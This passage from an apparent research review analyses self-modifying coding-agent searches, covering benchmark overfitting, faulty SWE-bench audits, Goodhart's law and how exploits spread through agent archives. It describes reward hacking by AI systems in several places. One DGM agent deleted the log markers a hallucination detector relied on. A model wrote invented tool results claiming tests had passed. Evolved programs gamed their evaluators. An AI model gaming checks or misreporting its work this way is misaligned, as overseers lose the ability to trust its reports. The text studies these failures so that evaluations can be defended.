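The 40.5-point gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is harder to interpret. In the first agent's scaffold, this newer model scored 19.0%, slightly below its predecessor's 20.0%, which suggests that the basic scaffold was limiting it. Removing that limit is a real improvement, but the size of the gain then depends on how poor the starting point was. The tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini also used 200 SWE-bench tasks, apparently the same ones as the search. They show that the gains carried over to other models, but not whether they would carry over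 to other tasks.

The agent evolved on Polyglot did much worse. If its SWE-bench test also used 200 tasks, the gain of 4.5 points is nine tasks, or about one standard error. With each of the two Claude models, it gained about three tasks out of 225, which is consistent with no improvement. Its changes may have mainly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini, the model it evolved with. They raised o3-mini's score on the full Polyglot benchmark to 30.7%, while the first, unevolved agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New).

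Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM on Polyglot's Python tasks alone. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python and somewhat worse on other languages than the agent from the run on all languages. On those other languages, it still clearly beat both the initial agent and Aider, a human-designed coding agent whose developer had been testing it on Polyglot.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the DGM's improvements reflect "general skill acquisition rather than overfitting", and they treat the gains of just over one point as further evidence that improvements carry over between models. The SWE-bench agent's results support their conclusion fairly well, but the Polyglot agent's results offer little support outside its own benchmark and model. Each agent came from a single run.

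### A search that never sees a score

One way to find out what selecting by score does to an agent is to compare it with a search that doesn't use scores. Ren and colleagues built one, called ELITE (short for Explore-then-Integrate). Each round has five steps:

1. A language model reads the agent's code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements. Each proposal names a limitation in the code and a way to fix it.
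2. The agent implements each proposal in a separate copy of itself.
3. Fixed scripts reject any child that doesn't compile, breaks a required interface or changes files that are off limits.
4. The agent reviews summaries of the remaining children and reads the full changes made by the most promising ones, usually one to three. It then rewrites the compatible parts as a single new version of the parent.
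5. The new version replaces the parent if it passes stricter checks, including a short trial of its main functions. Otherwise the parent stays.

In one round, one child reported whether a shell command had failed, another could read very long output without timing out, and the combined version did both. ELITE runs for ten rounds and keeps no archive. No child attempts a benchmark task during the search, so benchmark results cannot affect which changes survive.

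Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and HGM, using the same starting agent for all three. The DGM and HGM used results on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches. The researchers then froze the final agents and tested them on those 60 tasks, on 50 from SWE-bench Verified and on 50 from Polyglot. The changes from the starting agent, in percentage points, are in brackets:

| Model and method | Pro | Verified | Polyglot |
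|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% (+26.7) | 63.3% (−0.7) | 62.7% (−1.3) |
| HGM | 88.3% (+28.3) | 65.3% (+1.3) | 64.7% (+0.7) |
| ELITE | 85.6% (+25.6) | 73.3% (+9.3) | 69.3% (+5.3) |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus, starting agent | 33.3% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| DGM | 50.0% (+16.7) | 54.0% (+6.0) | 50.0% (0.0) |
| HGM | 48.3% (+15.0) | 54.0% (+6.0) | 58.0% (+8.0) |
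| ELITE | 45.6% (+12.3) | 56.7% (+8.7) | 61.3% (+11.3) |

With DeepSeek, the DGM and HGM improved greatly on the tasks that guided them and hardly at all on the other two benchmarks. These results are averages of three complete runs of each method. On both Verified and Polyglot, every ELITE run beat every DGM and HGM run, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain ELITE's lead.

The Qwen results are less striking because HGM gained on all three benchmarks, and ELITE led it by less than two tasks out of 50 on Verified and Polyglot. The DGM and HGM figures for Qwen also come from one run each.

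### How much of the gap is overfitting

The Pro scores are not directly comparable, because the DGM and HGM were tested on the same 60 tasks used in their searches, while those tasks were new to ELITE. Testing the frozen agents again should have removed much of the luck from the DGM and HGM scores, but not any advantage from fitting those tasks. ELITE might match or beat both of them on other Pro tasks. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, so testing all three agents on some of the others would be a simple way to find out.

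ELITE's gains were also uneven. With DeepSeek, it gained 25.6 points on Pro but only 9.3 on Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot, although no benchmark result had influenced its search. The starting agent scored about the same on all three, so Pro did not have more room for improvement. Pro tasks must depend more on whatever ELITE fixed in the scaffold.

Tests after one of the DeepSeek runs support this. The first update ELITE accepted raised the Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Of the seven children behind that update, six scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own, and the seventh, which had broken something, scored 3.3%. Almost any sensible repair to the starting agent therefore gave most of the gain on Pro. The DGM and HGM probably benefited from similar repairs, so much of the difference between their Pro gains and their other gains need not come from overfitting.

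It is still unclear why ELITE improved on Verified and Polyglot with DeepSeek when the DGM and HGM did not. Ren and colleagues tested several versions of ELITE that change how it builds the next agent:

| How the next agent is made | Pro | Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine compatible changes (ELITE) | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Keep the child that scores highest on 30 Pro tasks | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
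| Keep the child that a language model prefers | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| Keep the winner of SIFT-style paired comparisons | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% |
| Implement all seven proposals in one edit | 78.3% | 72.0% | 66.0% |

Choosing children by score raised the Pro result by 6.1 points over ELITE and lowered the other two by 3.3 and 7.3, which is the pattern overfitting would produce. But keeping a single child also lowered the other two results when no scores were used. The SIFT-style version, which used no scores, ended 18 points below the starting agent on Polyglot. Some of ELITE's advantage therefore seems to come from combining changes rather than from avoiding scores. Every result except ELITE's comes from a single run, and 3.3 points is less than two tasks out of 50.

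The methods in the main comparison also differ in other ways. The reported rates imply that ELITE attempted about 80 self-modifications in a DeepSeek run, compared with about 59 for HGM and 25 for the DGM. In their original designs, the DGM and HGM also write each change in response to a failed task, so their edits could fit the Pro tasks even if the choice of parents did not.

Ren and colleagues are testing their own method, but some of them also created HGM, so a careless HGM baseline is less likely. They also tried three, five, seven and nine proposals per round. Seven, the default, had the best average across the three benchmarks, while with three the agent ended below its starting score on Polyglot. If they chose seven after seeing these results, ELITE's reported scores also contain some selection bias.

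ELITE's changes carried over between models. The scaffold evolved with DeepSeek scored higher than the DGM's and HGM's on all three benchmarks when run with Qwen, and the scaffold evolved with Qwen came first or second on each when run with DeepSeek. In another run, ELITE started from mini-swe-agent, an established open-source agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. Scores rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on Pro, from 70.0% to 78.0% on Verified and from 72.0% to 78.0% on Polyglot. These gains are encouraging because mini-swe-agent is a much stronger starting point than the deliberately simple agent in the main comparison, but they too come from one run.

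### Faults in the benchmarks themselves

New tasks are useful only if passing them shows the ability researchers think it shows. Audits in 2026 found serious faults in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers found significant faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share could be higher because nobody audited the rest. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task did not specify. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out.

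The audit also found that models had already seen some of the answers, a problem called contamination. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each reproduced the original fix or specific details of the task text for some tasks. Tasks held out from the search are therefore not necessarily new to the model.

Contamination doesn't necessarily exaggerate the gain from evolution, because the starting agent uses the same model and has the same advantage. It could hide a gain, since a better scaffold can't improve on a task that the model already solves from memory. But a scaffold could also score higher by helping the model recall a known fix, and the score alone wouldn't distinguish this from better problem-solving.

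OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers counted 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

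If the 60 Pro tasks in the comparison by Ren and colleagues are typical, about 18 of them are broken. Scores above 85% suggest that agents can still pass many of these. The effect on a search depends on the fault. An overly strict test fails correct work, which adds noise, and it can reward an agent for guessing a project's naming habits, a skill of little use elsewhere. A test that checks too little passes incomplete work, so a careless agent can score as well as a thorough one. The engineers named insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

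### A test protocol

Before starting a search, researchers should divide their tasks into three sets. The search uses selection tasks to choose parents and to supply the failures that agents learn from. After the search, researchers use validation tasks to choose between a few finalists. They use the final tasks only to measure the score they report.

The final test needs a third set of tasks, because choosing an agent by its validation score biases that score upward. If five equally good finalists each take 100 tasks and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 6 points too high. Putting all the tasks from one software project into the same set is also safer, because otherwise an agent that has learned the project's conventions will carry that advantage into the final test.

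The final test should run both the starting agent and the evolved one several times on every task. Comparing the two agents task by task is more precise than comparing their overall scores, because both face the same easy and hard tasks. For two independent scores near 50% on 200 tasks, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points. If the two agents get different results on only a fifth of the tasks, the task-by-task comparison reduces this to about 3 points. More attempts average out the luck of a single run but can't correct for an unusual set of tasks, so after a few attempts, adding tasks is usually better.

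Changing one condition at a time helps to identify why a gain shrinks:

| Test of both agents | What a smaller gain suggests |
|---|---|
| Selection tasks again | Luck in the original score |
| New tasks from the same benchmark | Fitting the selection tasks |
| Another benchmark, same model | Reliance on the benchmark's projects, languages or format |
| Same final tasks, another model | Changes that suit only the original model |

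A smaller gain with another model is not always a problem. If the agent will only run on one model, fixing that model's weaknesses is useful, but the gain may disappear when a new version replaces the model.

All of these tests evaluate one agent. Repeating them many times gives a precise score for that agent but doesn't show whether the search method would find another as good. To judge the method, researchers need to repeat the whole search, ideally at least three times, and report every run instead of only the best one.

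The method should also be compared with a baseline that uses the same number of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, studied 600 runs of systems that evolve programs, covering three methods and five problems. Producing an evolved program took about six times as many tokens as writing one independently from the problem description. They compared the two approaches using equal numbers of tokens and discarded programs that had gamed the scorer. Evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and problem, one of which was too close to call. In the other three, all on the same geometry problem, it won by 23% to 28%.

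These systems evolve solutions to a single problem, so the result may not apply to agents that rewrite themselves. When the two methods were compared, evolution was still improving, while independent sampling had nearly levelled off on most problems, so a larger budget might widen the gap. For agents, a comparable baseline would use the same budget to make many separate edits to the starting agent, then choose the best with the same selection tasks. This baseline could be hard to beat, because in the ELITE run above, six of the first seven edits each achieved most of the final gain on Pro.

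New tasks will not expose cheating if the same evaluator marks them and the exploit works on every task. Somebody should therefore read a sample of the passing solutions and check the tests they passed, paying extra attention to tasks that only the evolved agent passes. If the researchers change the search after seeing results on the final tasks, those tasks have become validation tasks, and the next version should be tested on a new final set.

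## How a misleading score spreads through an archive

An agent's children copy its code, so they don't inherit a lucky test result, but they do inherit an exploit if it is part of the code, as it usually is. If a parent's prompt tells the language model to look for the hidden tests, every child starts with the same instruction and keeps it unless an edit removes it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an ordinary agent's trick ends with that agent, whereas a trick built into an evolving design passes to all its descendants. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless.

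### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually summarized as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical patterns tended to break down when governments relied on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this happens, all of which can occur in a search over agents.

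Regressional Goodhart is the winner's luck described in the previous section, in which choosing high scores also selects for random error. Manheim and Garrabrant call this unavoidable with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest variant to handle, since researchers can expect the winner to do worse next time. Stronger selection makes the problem worse. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) models a population whose members inherit their true fitness but are selected on a noisy measure of it. In this model, increasing selection beyond a certain point favours the luckiest and slows adaptation.

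In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between a score and what it is meant to measure holds for ordinary scores but fails for extreme ones. On SWE-bench Pro, a rise from 30% to 50% probably reflects better programming. But if about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, an agent that scores 90% must pass at least two thirds of the broken ones, and some of those reward guessing a name that the task never mentions. *Embedded Agency* notes that this variant is harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply only when optimisation reaches unfamiliar cases.

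Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing whatever made it informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but padding a poor answer doesn't improve it. Similarly, careful coding agents may run more tests than careless ones, but if a search gave a bonus for running tests, a child agent could earn it by running the same test fifty times. A child could also raise its score more directly by editing the marking script.

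Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. The standard story is that British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. An agent search faces this problem when the language model infers how the evaluator assigns scores and writes code to satisfy the scoring instead of the task. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated its own models as too weak to do this, but warned that later ones might. A search can also spread accidental exploits, since they raise the score just as much as deliberate ones.

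The damage depends on how large the errors in the score can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, where it harms it. They prove that which form applies depends on the distribution of the gap between goal and measure, and that rare but very large gaps make harm more likely. Noise on 60 tasks seldom moves a score by more than 15 percentage points, while an exploit can add 60. The proof concerns optimisation pushed to its limit, and a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so the result is only a rough guide to a real search.

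### A gamed agent joins the archive

This example uses hypothetical figures and the four agents from the earlier comparison of selection rules. A scores 20% and has five working children, B scores 40% and has one, C scores 50% and has four, and D scores 30% and has none. A new agent, E (unrelated to the E in the HGM example), solves 30% of the tasks legitimately, like D, but passes another 60% through an exploit, so its score is 90%. It has no children yet.

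The DGM's rule gives E a weight of 0.982, while the other four have 0.362 between them:

| State of the archive | E | E's children | A to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| E has just arrived | 73% | – | 27% |
| E has four children, leaving out the children's own weights | 35% | – | 65% |
| The four children inherit the exploit and score 90% | 4% | 88% | 8% |

The penalty for having children would by itself lower E's chance of selection to 35%. But the penalty applies to each agent separately, so E's children start with full weight, like the near-copies in the earlier example, and the lineage ends up with 92% of the total weight.

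Whether the exploit's total weight rises or falls depends on how likely E's children are to inherit it. E's first working child halves E's own weight, so the total falls on average unless that child has at least an even chance of inheriting the exploit. The second child reduces E's weight by only another sixth of its original value, so a one in six chance of inheritance is then enough to keep the total from falling. Since a child begins as a copy, the real chance is probably much higher for any exploit written into the scaffold.

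Once this lineage dominates, scores barely differ between its better and worse programmers. Suppose the exploit passes six out of every seven tasks that an agent would otherwise fail, which gives E its 60 points. If an agent without the exploit improves from 30% to 40%, the score term in the DGM's rule more than doubles, from 0.12 to 0.27. If one of E's descendants makes the same improvement, its score rises only from 90% to 91.4%, less than one task out of 60, and its score term grows by about 0.2%. Real improvements may still appear in the lineage, but selection does almost nothing to spread them.

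### What happens to true quality

The Price equation, named after the evolutionary theorist George Price, separates the effect of choosing parents from the effect of changing them. Let Q be an agent's true quality and w its expected number of children:

```
change in mean Q = Cov(w, Q) / mean(w)
                 + average of (child's Q - parent's Q)
```

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if better agents tend to have more children. The first term equals the average quality of the chosen parents minus the average quality of all agents. The second term is the average change that an edit makes, weighting each parent by its number of children.

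The equation normally compares one generation with the next. An archive keeps its parents, so here the left side is the expected quality of the next child minus the archive's current average quality.

Now write the score as quality plus exploit, Q + X, where X is the share of tasks passed dishonestly. If an agent's expected number of children is proportional to its score, the first term becomes

```
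(Var(Q) + Cov(Q, X)) / mean(Q + X)
```

Var(Q) measures how much quality varies between agents, and it can't be negative. Choosing parents by score therefore raises average quality unless exploits help weaker agents so much more than stronger ones that Cov(Q, X) is negative and larger in size than Var(Q). Weaker agents have more to gain from cheating, because it adds nothing on a task the agent would have solved anyway. For the score itself, the same term equals the variance of the scores divided by their mean, so selection by score can never lower the average score, even when it lowers average quality.

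In the five-agent archive, average quality is 34% and the average score is 46%. The chosen parents differ from those averages as follows:

| Selection rule | Parents' quality if E were honest | Parents' quality with the exploit | Parents' score with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-proportional | 37.1% | 35.2% | 58.7% |
| DGM's rule | 36.8% | 32.4% | 76.3% |

Under fitness-proportional selection, the exploit removes more than half the benefit of choosing parents by score. Under the DGM's rule, it turns a gain of 2.8 points into a loss of 1.6. Edits would then have to add an average of 1.6 points of real ability for the next child to match the archive, even though the scores would be rising rapidly.

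The equation applies to any trait that the score leaves out. If a safety check slows an agent down and makes it fail a few tasks, agents without the check will have more children. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* describes this loss of safety checks as a second pressure against safety, alongside reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that the DGM's self-improvement could amplify misalignment over generations if the benchmark guiding it is incomplete. They found no harmful behaviour in the agents they produced.

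*Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* points out that the Price equation is a mathematical identity and cannot predict later changes without further information. Predicting the next ten children would require knowing how future edits will affect both quality and exploits. The equation is more useful for examining a finished run. Researchers can test a sample of archived agents with a separate, carefully checked evaluator, then calculate the covariance between the agents' quality and their number of children. A covariance near or below zero would mean that the search was choosing parents no better than average, even if their scores were high.

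### Perfect scores

The DGM excludes agents with perfect scores from selection, so a child that cheats on every task and gets 100% never becomes a parent. But if a child that cheats slightly less well and passes 59 of 60 tasks joined A to D, it would have a 73% chance of selection, the same as E. If all four of E's children had perfected the exploit, none could be chosen, and the lineage's only chance of selection would be E's own 35%.

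Excluding perfect scorers from parent selection is a poor defence, since it stops only the most complete exploits and leaves nearly complete ones as the most likely parents. The perfect scorer also stays in the archive, where anyone who picks the final agent by score will choose it. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a gamed score of 100% on 30 security tasks where the original scaffold had scored 46.7%. Hyperagents keeps perfect scorers eligible as parents, so an agent with a complete exploit could also produce offspring there.

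### The same exploit under other selection rules

The next table shows the share of draws that go to agents carrying the exploit. In the last column, E again has four children, but none inherits the exploit and each scores 30%. HGM uses counts of passed and failed tests, so its row assumes that every agent has taken 20 tests early in the search. The row also leaves out the older agents' children.

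| Selection rule | E has just arrived | Four children inherit the exploit | No child inherits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20% | 56% | 11% |
| Fitness-proportional | 39% | 76% | 26% |
| DGM's rule | 73% | 92% | 19% |
| HGM's lineage rule | over 99% | over 99% | about 10% |
| Always the best | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Uniform selection gives the exploit no advantage. The 56% under uniform selection assumes that E already has four children, which would take much longer if E were chosen in only a fifth of the draws. Fitness-proportional selection is fairly resistant because tripling an agent's score only triples its weight. The DGM's curve gives E more than eight times the weight of D, which has the same real ability and number of children.

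Greedy selection does badly even if no child inherits the exploit, because the search keeps modifying E until an honest agent scores above 90% or the budget runs out.

HGM's lineage rule is the most sensitive to whether E's children inherit the exploit. If they don't, their results lower E's pooled pass rate from 90% to 42%, below C's 50%, and the search rarely chooses E as a parent. The DGM's rule never uses the children's results to revise E's score. But if the children do inherit the exploit, HGM concentrates on the lineage even more than the DGM does, as the earlier comparison of a cheating and an honest lineage suggests.

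### When an exploit takes over

An exploit is likely to take over an archive if it is easy to find, adds a lot to the score and passes to children. If one working child in 50 discovers an exploit, a search with 41 working children, like the DGM's SWE-bench run, has a 56% chance of finding it at least once. At one in 500, the chance is 8%. Designers often can't tell beforehand how rare an exploit will be. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes reward hacks as a frequent problem in AlphaEvolve experiments. They still emerged after a critique agent had checked the set-up for common loopholes.

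An exploit is more dangerous the further it lifts an agent's score above those of honest agents. If E's exploit added only 5 points, E would score 35% and get 34% of the draws, compared with 25% if it were honest, and an honest agent could overtake it with one good edit. Even a large exploit is less dangerous in a strong archive. Under the DGM's rule, an honest agent that scores 80% has a score term 97% as large as E's, because the curve is nearly flat at the top. An exploit is therefore most dangerous when it is discovered early, while honest scores are still low.

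Many exploits pass to children by default because they are written into the scaffold. *Harmony Harness* reports that DGM runs repeatedly produced children with hardcoded features of the search tasks, such as an assumption that every bug was of one particular kind. But a false pass that depends on an unusual answer from the language model may not happen again in the child's tests. An exploit is also unlikely to take over the archive if it requires several edits that bring no benefit until all are in place, because selection does not preserve the early ones.

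A single exploit can take over a search over programs. In the worst run that Oved and colleagues found on a scheduling task, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. Those programs were solutions to a fixed problem, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen with self-modifying agents.

### A long-run model of self-designing AI

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models many generations of programs that design their successors, while people decide how many resources each lineage receives. Each program has fixed probabilities of producing each possible successor, and its fitness is the amount of computing that people allocate to its descendants. The programs form an endless tree, and evolution never returns to an earlier one. A program may have little in common with its parent, whereas biological models usually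 assume small, random mutations.

Fitness does not have to rise in this model, because the basic assumptions allow a chain of programs that each design a worse successor. Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's lineage grows per generation. A group of programs takes over if its guaranteed long-run growth rate is higher than the fastest rate the others can sustain. HGM also evaluates agents by their descendants, but it tries to estimate the best agent a lineage will contain, while the lineage exponent measures how fast the lineage multiplies.

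Harris adds two assumptions to guarantee improvement. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. The population's mean fitness then converges to the highest value that any reachable program can approach. Without the limit on fitness, a large share of programs may keep turning out badly even as the mean grows.

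Scores in a DGM archive are bounded, and keeping every working agent partly does what locked copies do. But an agent's weight in the DGM falls as it has children, and a run ends after 80 iterations, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. The model also leaves out communication between programs, strategic behaviour and the merging of code from different branches. ELITE routinely merges code, and a merge could carry over an exploit along with a useful change.

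Harris then divides fitness into genuine capability and deception of human evaluators:

```
fitness(c, d) = capability part(c) + deception part(d)
```

The two parts evolve independently. Under the locking and boundedness assumptions, both converge to their highest reachable values, because total fitness can reach its maximum only if both parts do. The proof would also hold if d stood for an exploit in an automatic test instead of deception.

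The conclusion about capability depends heavily on the assumption that the two parts of the score add together. In the example of E, the exploit contributes less as honest ability grows. If an exploit passed every task, all agents that carried it would score 100% regardless of ability, and selection would no longer favour capability. Evolution could then settle on agents that program badly.

### Objective tests or human judgement

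Harris tentatively concludes that objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, may be safer than human judgement for deciding which agents reproduce. Harris acknowledges that such criteria would still permit reward hacking, but they would remove the specific pressure to deceive people, because an agent gains nothing from being persuasive if only a test decides whether it has children.

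Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that automatic checks measure only a narrow part of what the designers want, although people often assume these checks are robust because they are objective. A test that checks only the final answer gives the same score to a sound solution and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. A coding agent may also be able to rewrite the tests. In the study by Oved and colleagues, three of the five automatic scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task.

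The case for objective tests is still reasonable, mainly because researchers who suspect cheating can rerun a fixed test, find the loophole and close it. If the search has instead selected for agents that mislead people, those agents may also mislead the person who inspects them. Objective tests lose this advantage if nobody notices the loophole, and rerunning a faulty test will reproduce the same false score.

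It is also hard to keep human judgement out of selection. In Harris's model, fitness includes anything that affects how many descendants a program has, so a reviewer who removes suspicious agents from the pool of parents is part of the fitness function, even if a benchmark produces all the scores. Such a review helps because most honest agents pass it and many cheats fail. But the reviewer misses some cheats, and their children inherit whatever made them hard to recognise.

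## Recorded cases of gamed scores

Like the hypothetical Agent E in the previous section, some agents and programs in real searches have scored highly without doing the job. The clearest published case from a search over agents comes from the DGM, in a side experiment on a fault other than weak programming. Most of the other detailed accounts come from searches over ordinary programs or prompts, where each candidate is an answer to one fixed problem and never rewrites itself.

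### The agent that removed the markers

The experiment concerned a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the model behind the DGM's agents on SWE-bench. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes stopped calling tools and instead wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and described what each one checked, although it had not run any of them.

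Zhang and colleagues wanted agents that prevented invented tool use. They replaced the usual fitness with a score from 0 to 2, averaged over SWE-bench tasks. They used only three tasks because a model that invented tool results on one task was likely to do so on others. An agent earned one point on a task if its log contained no invented tool use, and a second if it also used a tool in every call to the model.

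The detector relied on special markers that the agent's code wrote to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating earlier tool calls instead of making one. The weakness was that the agents could edit the code that wrote the markers, because it was part of the scaffold.

In a search of 150 iterations, Agent 96 reached 1.67, the second-highest score. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented tool call from the output when the code could tell that no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues consider this a partial solution and not a hack. The remedy is borderline, because deleting the invented text also deletes what the detector looks for, but it does target the fault.

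Agent 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. Its parent's code wrote three marked entries to the log for each tool call. Although the agent had been instructed not to change the markers, the new code wrote a single record with the tool's name, input and result, and no markers. Without them, the detector found nothing, and the model could go on inventing results.

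Zhang and colleagues found that agent 114 had not solved the problem and traced its score to this edit, but they don't say what made them look or how the agent earned the second point on each task. The exploit appeared even though they had already hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. They report that hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible but give no rates, so readers can't tell how much hiding them helped. They also don't report repairing the detector and rerunning the search.

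Across three tasks, agent 96 earned five of the six available points. Agent 114, which disabled the detector, earned all six, so selecting the top scorer would have meant choosing agent 114.

It's unclear whether the model meant to defeat the detector. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, which a programmer might well make to tidy up a log. The model couldn't see the checking functions, but the instruction to leave the markers alone was a hint that they mattered.

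Other reports from agent searches give less detail. *Harmony Harness* reports hardcoded task features and a gamed 100% score. In SIFT, Fu and colleagues blocked proposals to relax the test system.

### A compression method that compressed nothing

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for a program that would save memory by discarding most of a language model's KV cache while losing little accuracy. The KV cache holds intermediate results for every token of the prompt, and when the prompt is long it can take up more memory than the model itself. The researchers measured the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on RULER, a benchmark of 13 long-prompt tasks.

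In two of four runs, the best program scored 95.6 when told to discard 88% of the cache. The model with its full cache scored 95.7. Both programs owed their scores to one small change:

```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]    # original: keep the k best tokens
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)         # evolved: keep every token
```

The function `np.argpartition` reorders the tokens so that the k highest-scoring ones come last, and `[-k:]` selects them. Without `[-k:]`, the program returned every token. The evaluator measured accuracy but didn't count the tokens, so the program appeared to compress extremely well when it wasn't compressing at all.

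Poudel and colleagues became suspicious because the scores were so close to the uncompressed result. They checked which tokens the two programs kept and found that both kept every token. They then restored the missing code in both programs and made the evaluator reject any program that kept the wrong number of tokens.

| Program | Score during the search | Score after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Best from the second run | 95.6 | 68.2 |
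| Best from the fourth run | 95.6 | 27.0 |

An existing method, ChunkKV, scored 69.2 in the same test, and the best policy in the study scored 84.6. The exploit had therefore hidden a 41-point gap between a program about as good as ChunkKV and one that was nearly useless. While both scored 95.6, selection by score could not favor the better one.

A longer run produced the same exploit in a different place. This time the search was supposed to edit only the formula that scores tokens and leave the function that selects them unchanged. By iteration 1,073, it had found a genuine program that scored 90.7, about half a point below the study's best policy under those conditions. At iteration 1,264, a new program took the lead with 95.6 by dropping `[-k:]` from the selection function. The search discarded the genuine program, but Poudel and colleagues still reported the genuine program as the run's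 result.

Only markers in the file separated the fixed function from the editable code. OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't tell the language model about the markers, and the software didn't reject edits outside them. Earlier in the run, another edit had cut a data structure in the protected code from 22 fields to 5. The model probably crossed a boundary it hadn't been told about, rather than trying to get around the evaluator.

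### A list that lied about its length

The AlphaEvolve experiments in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* give a broader but less detailed picture. Over three months, 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments to find new mathematical constructions for problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability. In each experiment, a Python evaluation function that AlphaEvolve could not modify scored the candidates.

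One user reported that AlphaEvolve had written a new type of list and changed what its length meant. A Python program can define its own list type, including the length it reports. For example, if the task is to cover a set of points with as few lines as possible, and the evaluator counts the lines by checking the list's length, a candidate could return twelve lines in a list that reports a length of five. The score would be false even though the evaluator's code was intact, because the count came from an object that the candidate had built.

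The mathematicians seldom read the programs, which could be more than a thousand lines long. They judged whether progress was real by looking at the score chart, the constructions and pictures of the constructions. One said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Users then rewrote the evaluation function and started again, and many tried short runs before starting long ones. A critique agent checked experiments beforehand and was useful against familiar loopholes, but it relied on a prompt listing patterns the AlphaEvolve team had already seen.

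### Attack prompts that crashed the server

Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem when they used AlphaEvolve, separately from their search for probe designs, to find jailbreak prompts that would expose weaknesses in their safeguards. The evaluator counted a missing response as a successful attack. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes made the prompts so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and these crashes were scored as successes.

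The researchers mitigated the problem by changing the metric to count a missing response as a failure. They don't say how they noticed the exploit, but they describe surprising failures of this kind as common. Besides distorting the experiment's scores, the exploit actually crashed the servers.

### What carries over to agents

In all these cases the score depended on something the candidate controlled. The DGM's detector relied on markers written by the agent's code, the compression test didn't check that programs discarded the right number of tokens, and the mathematician's evaluator used the length that a list reported for itself. Agents usually control more than ordinary programs do, because they write logs, run commands and edit several files, so there are more ways for their scores to depend on unchecked information.

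The repairs carry over less well to coding agents. A compression program must keep an exact number of tokens, so a one-line check of the token count closes that loophole. No equally simple check shows whether a change to a scaffold has made an agent a better programmer.

Program searches also make many more attempts than agent searches. The second compression exploit appeared after 1,264 iterations, while each of the DGM's main runs stopped after 80. An agent search therefore has fewer chances to find a rare exploit, but an exploit written into an agent's scaffold can affect every task the agent attempts, and the agent's children inherit it.

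### What a language model adds to mutation

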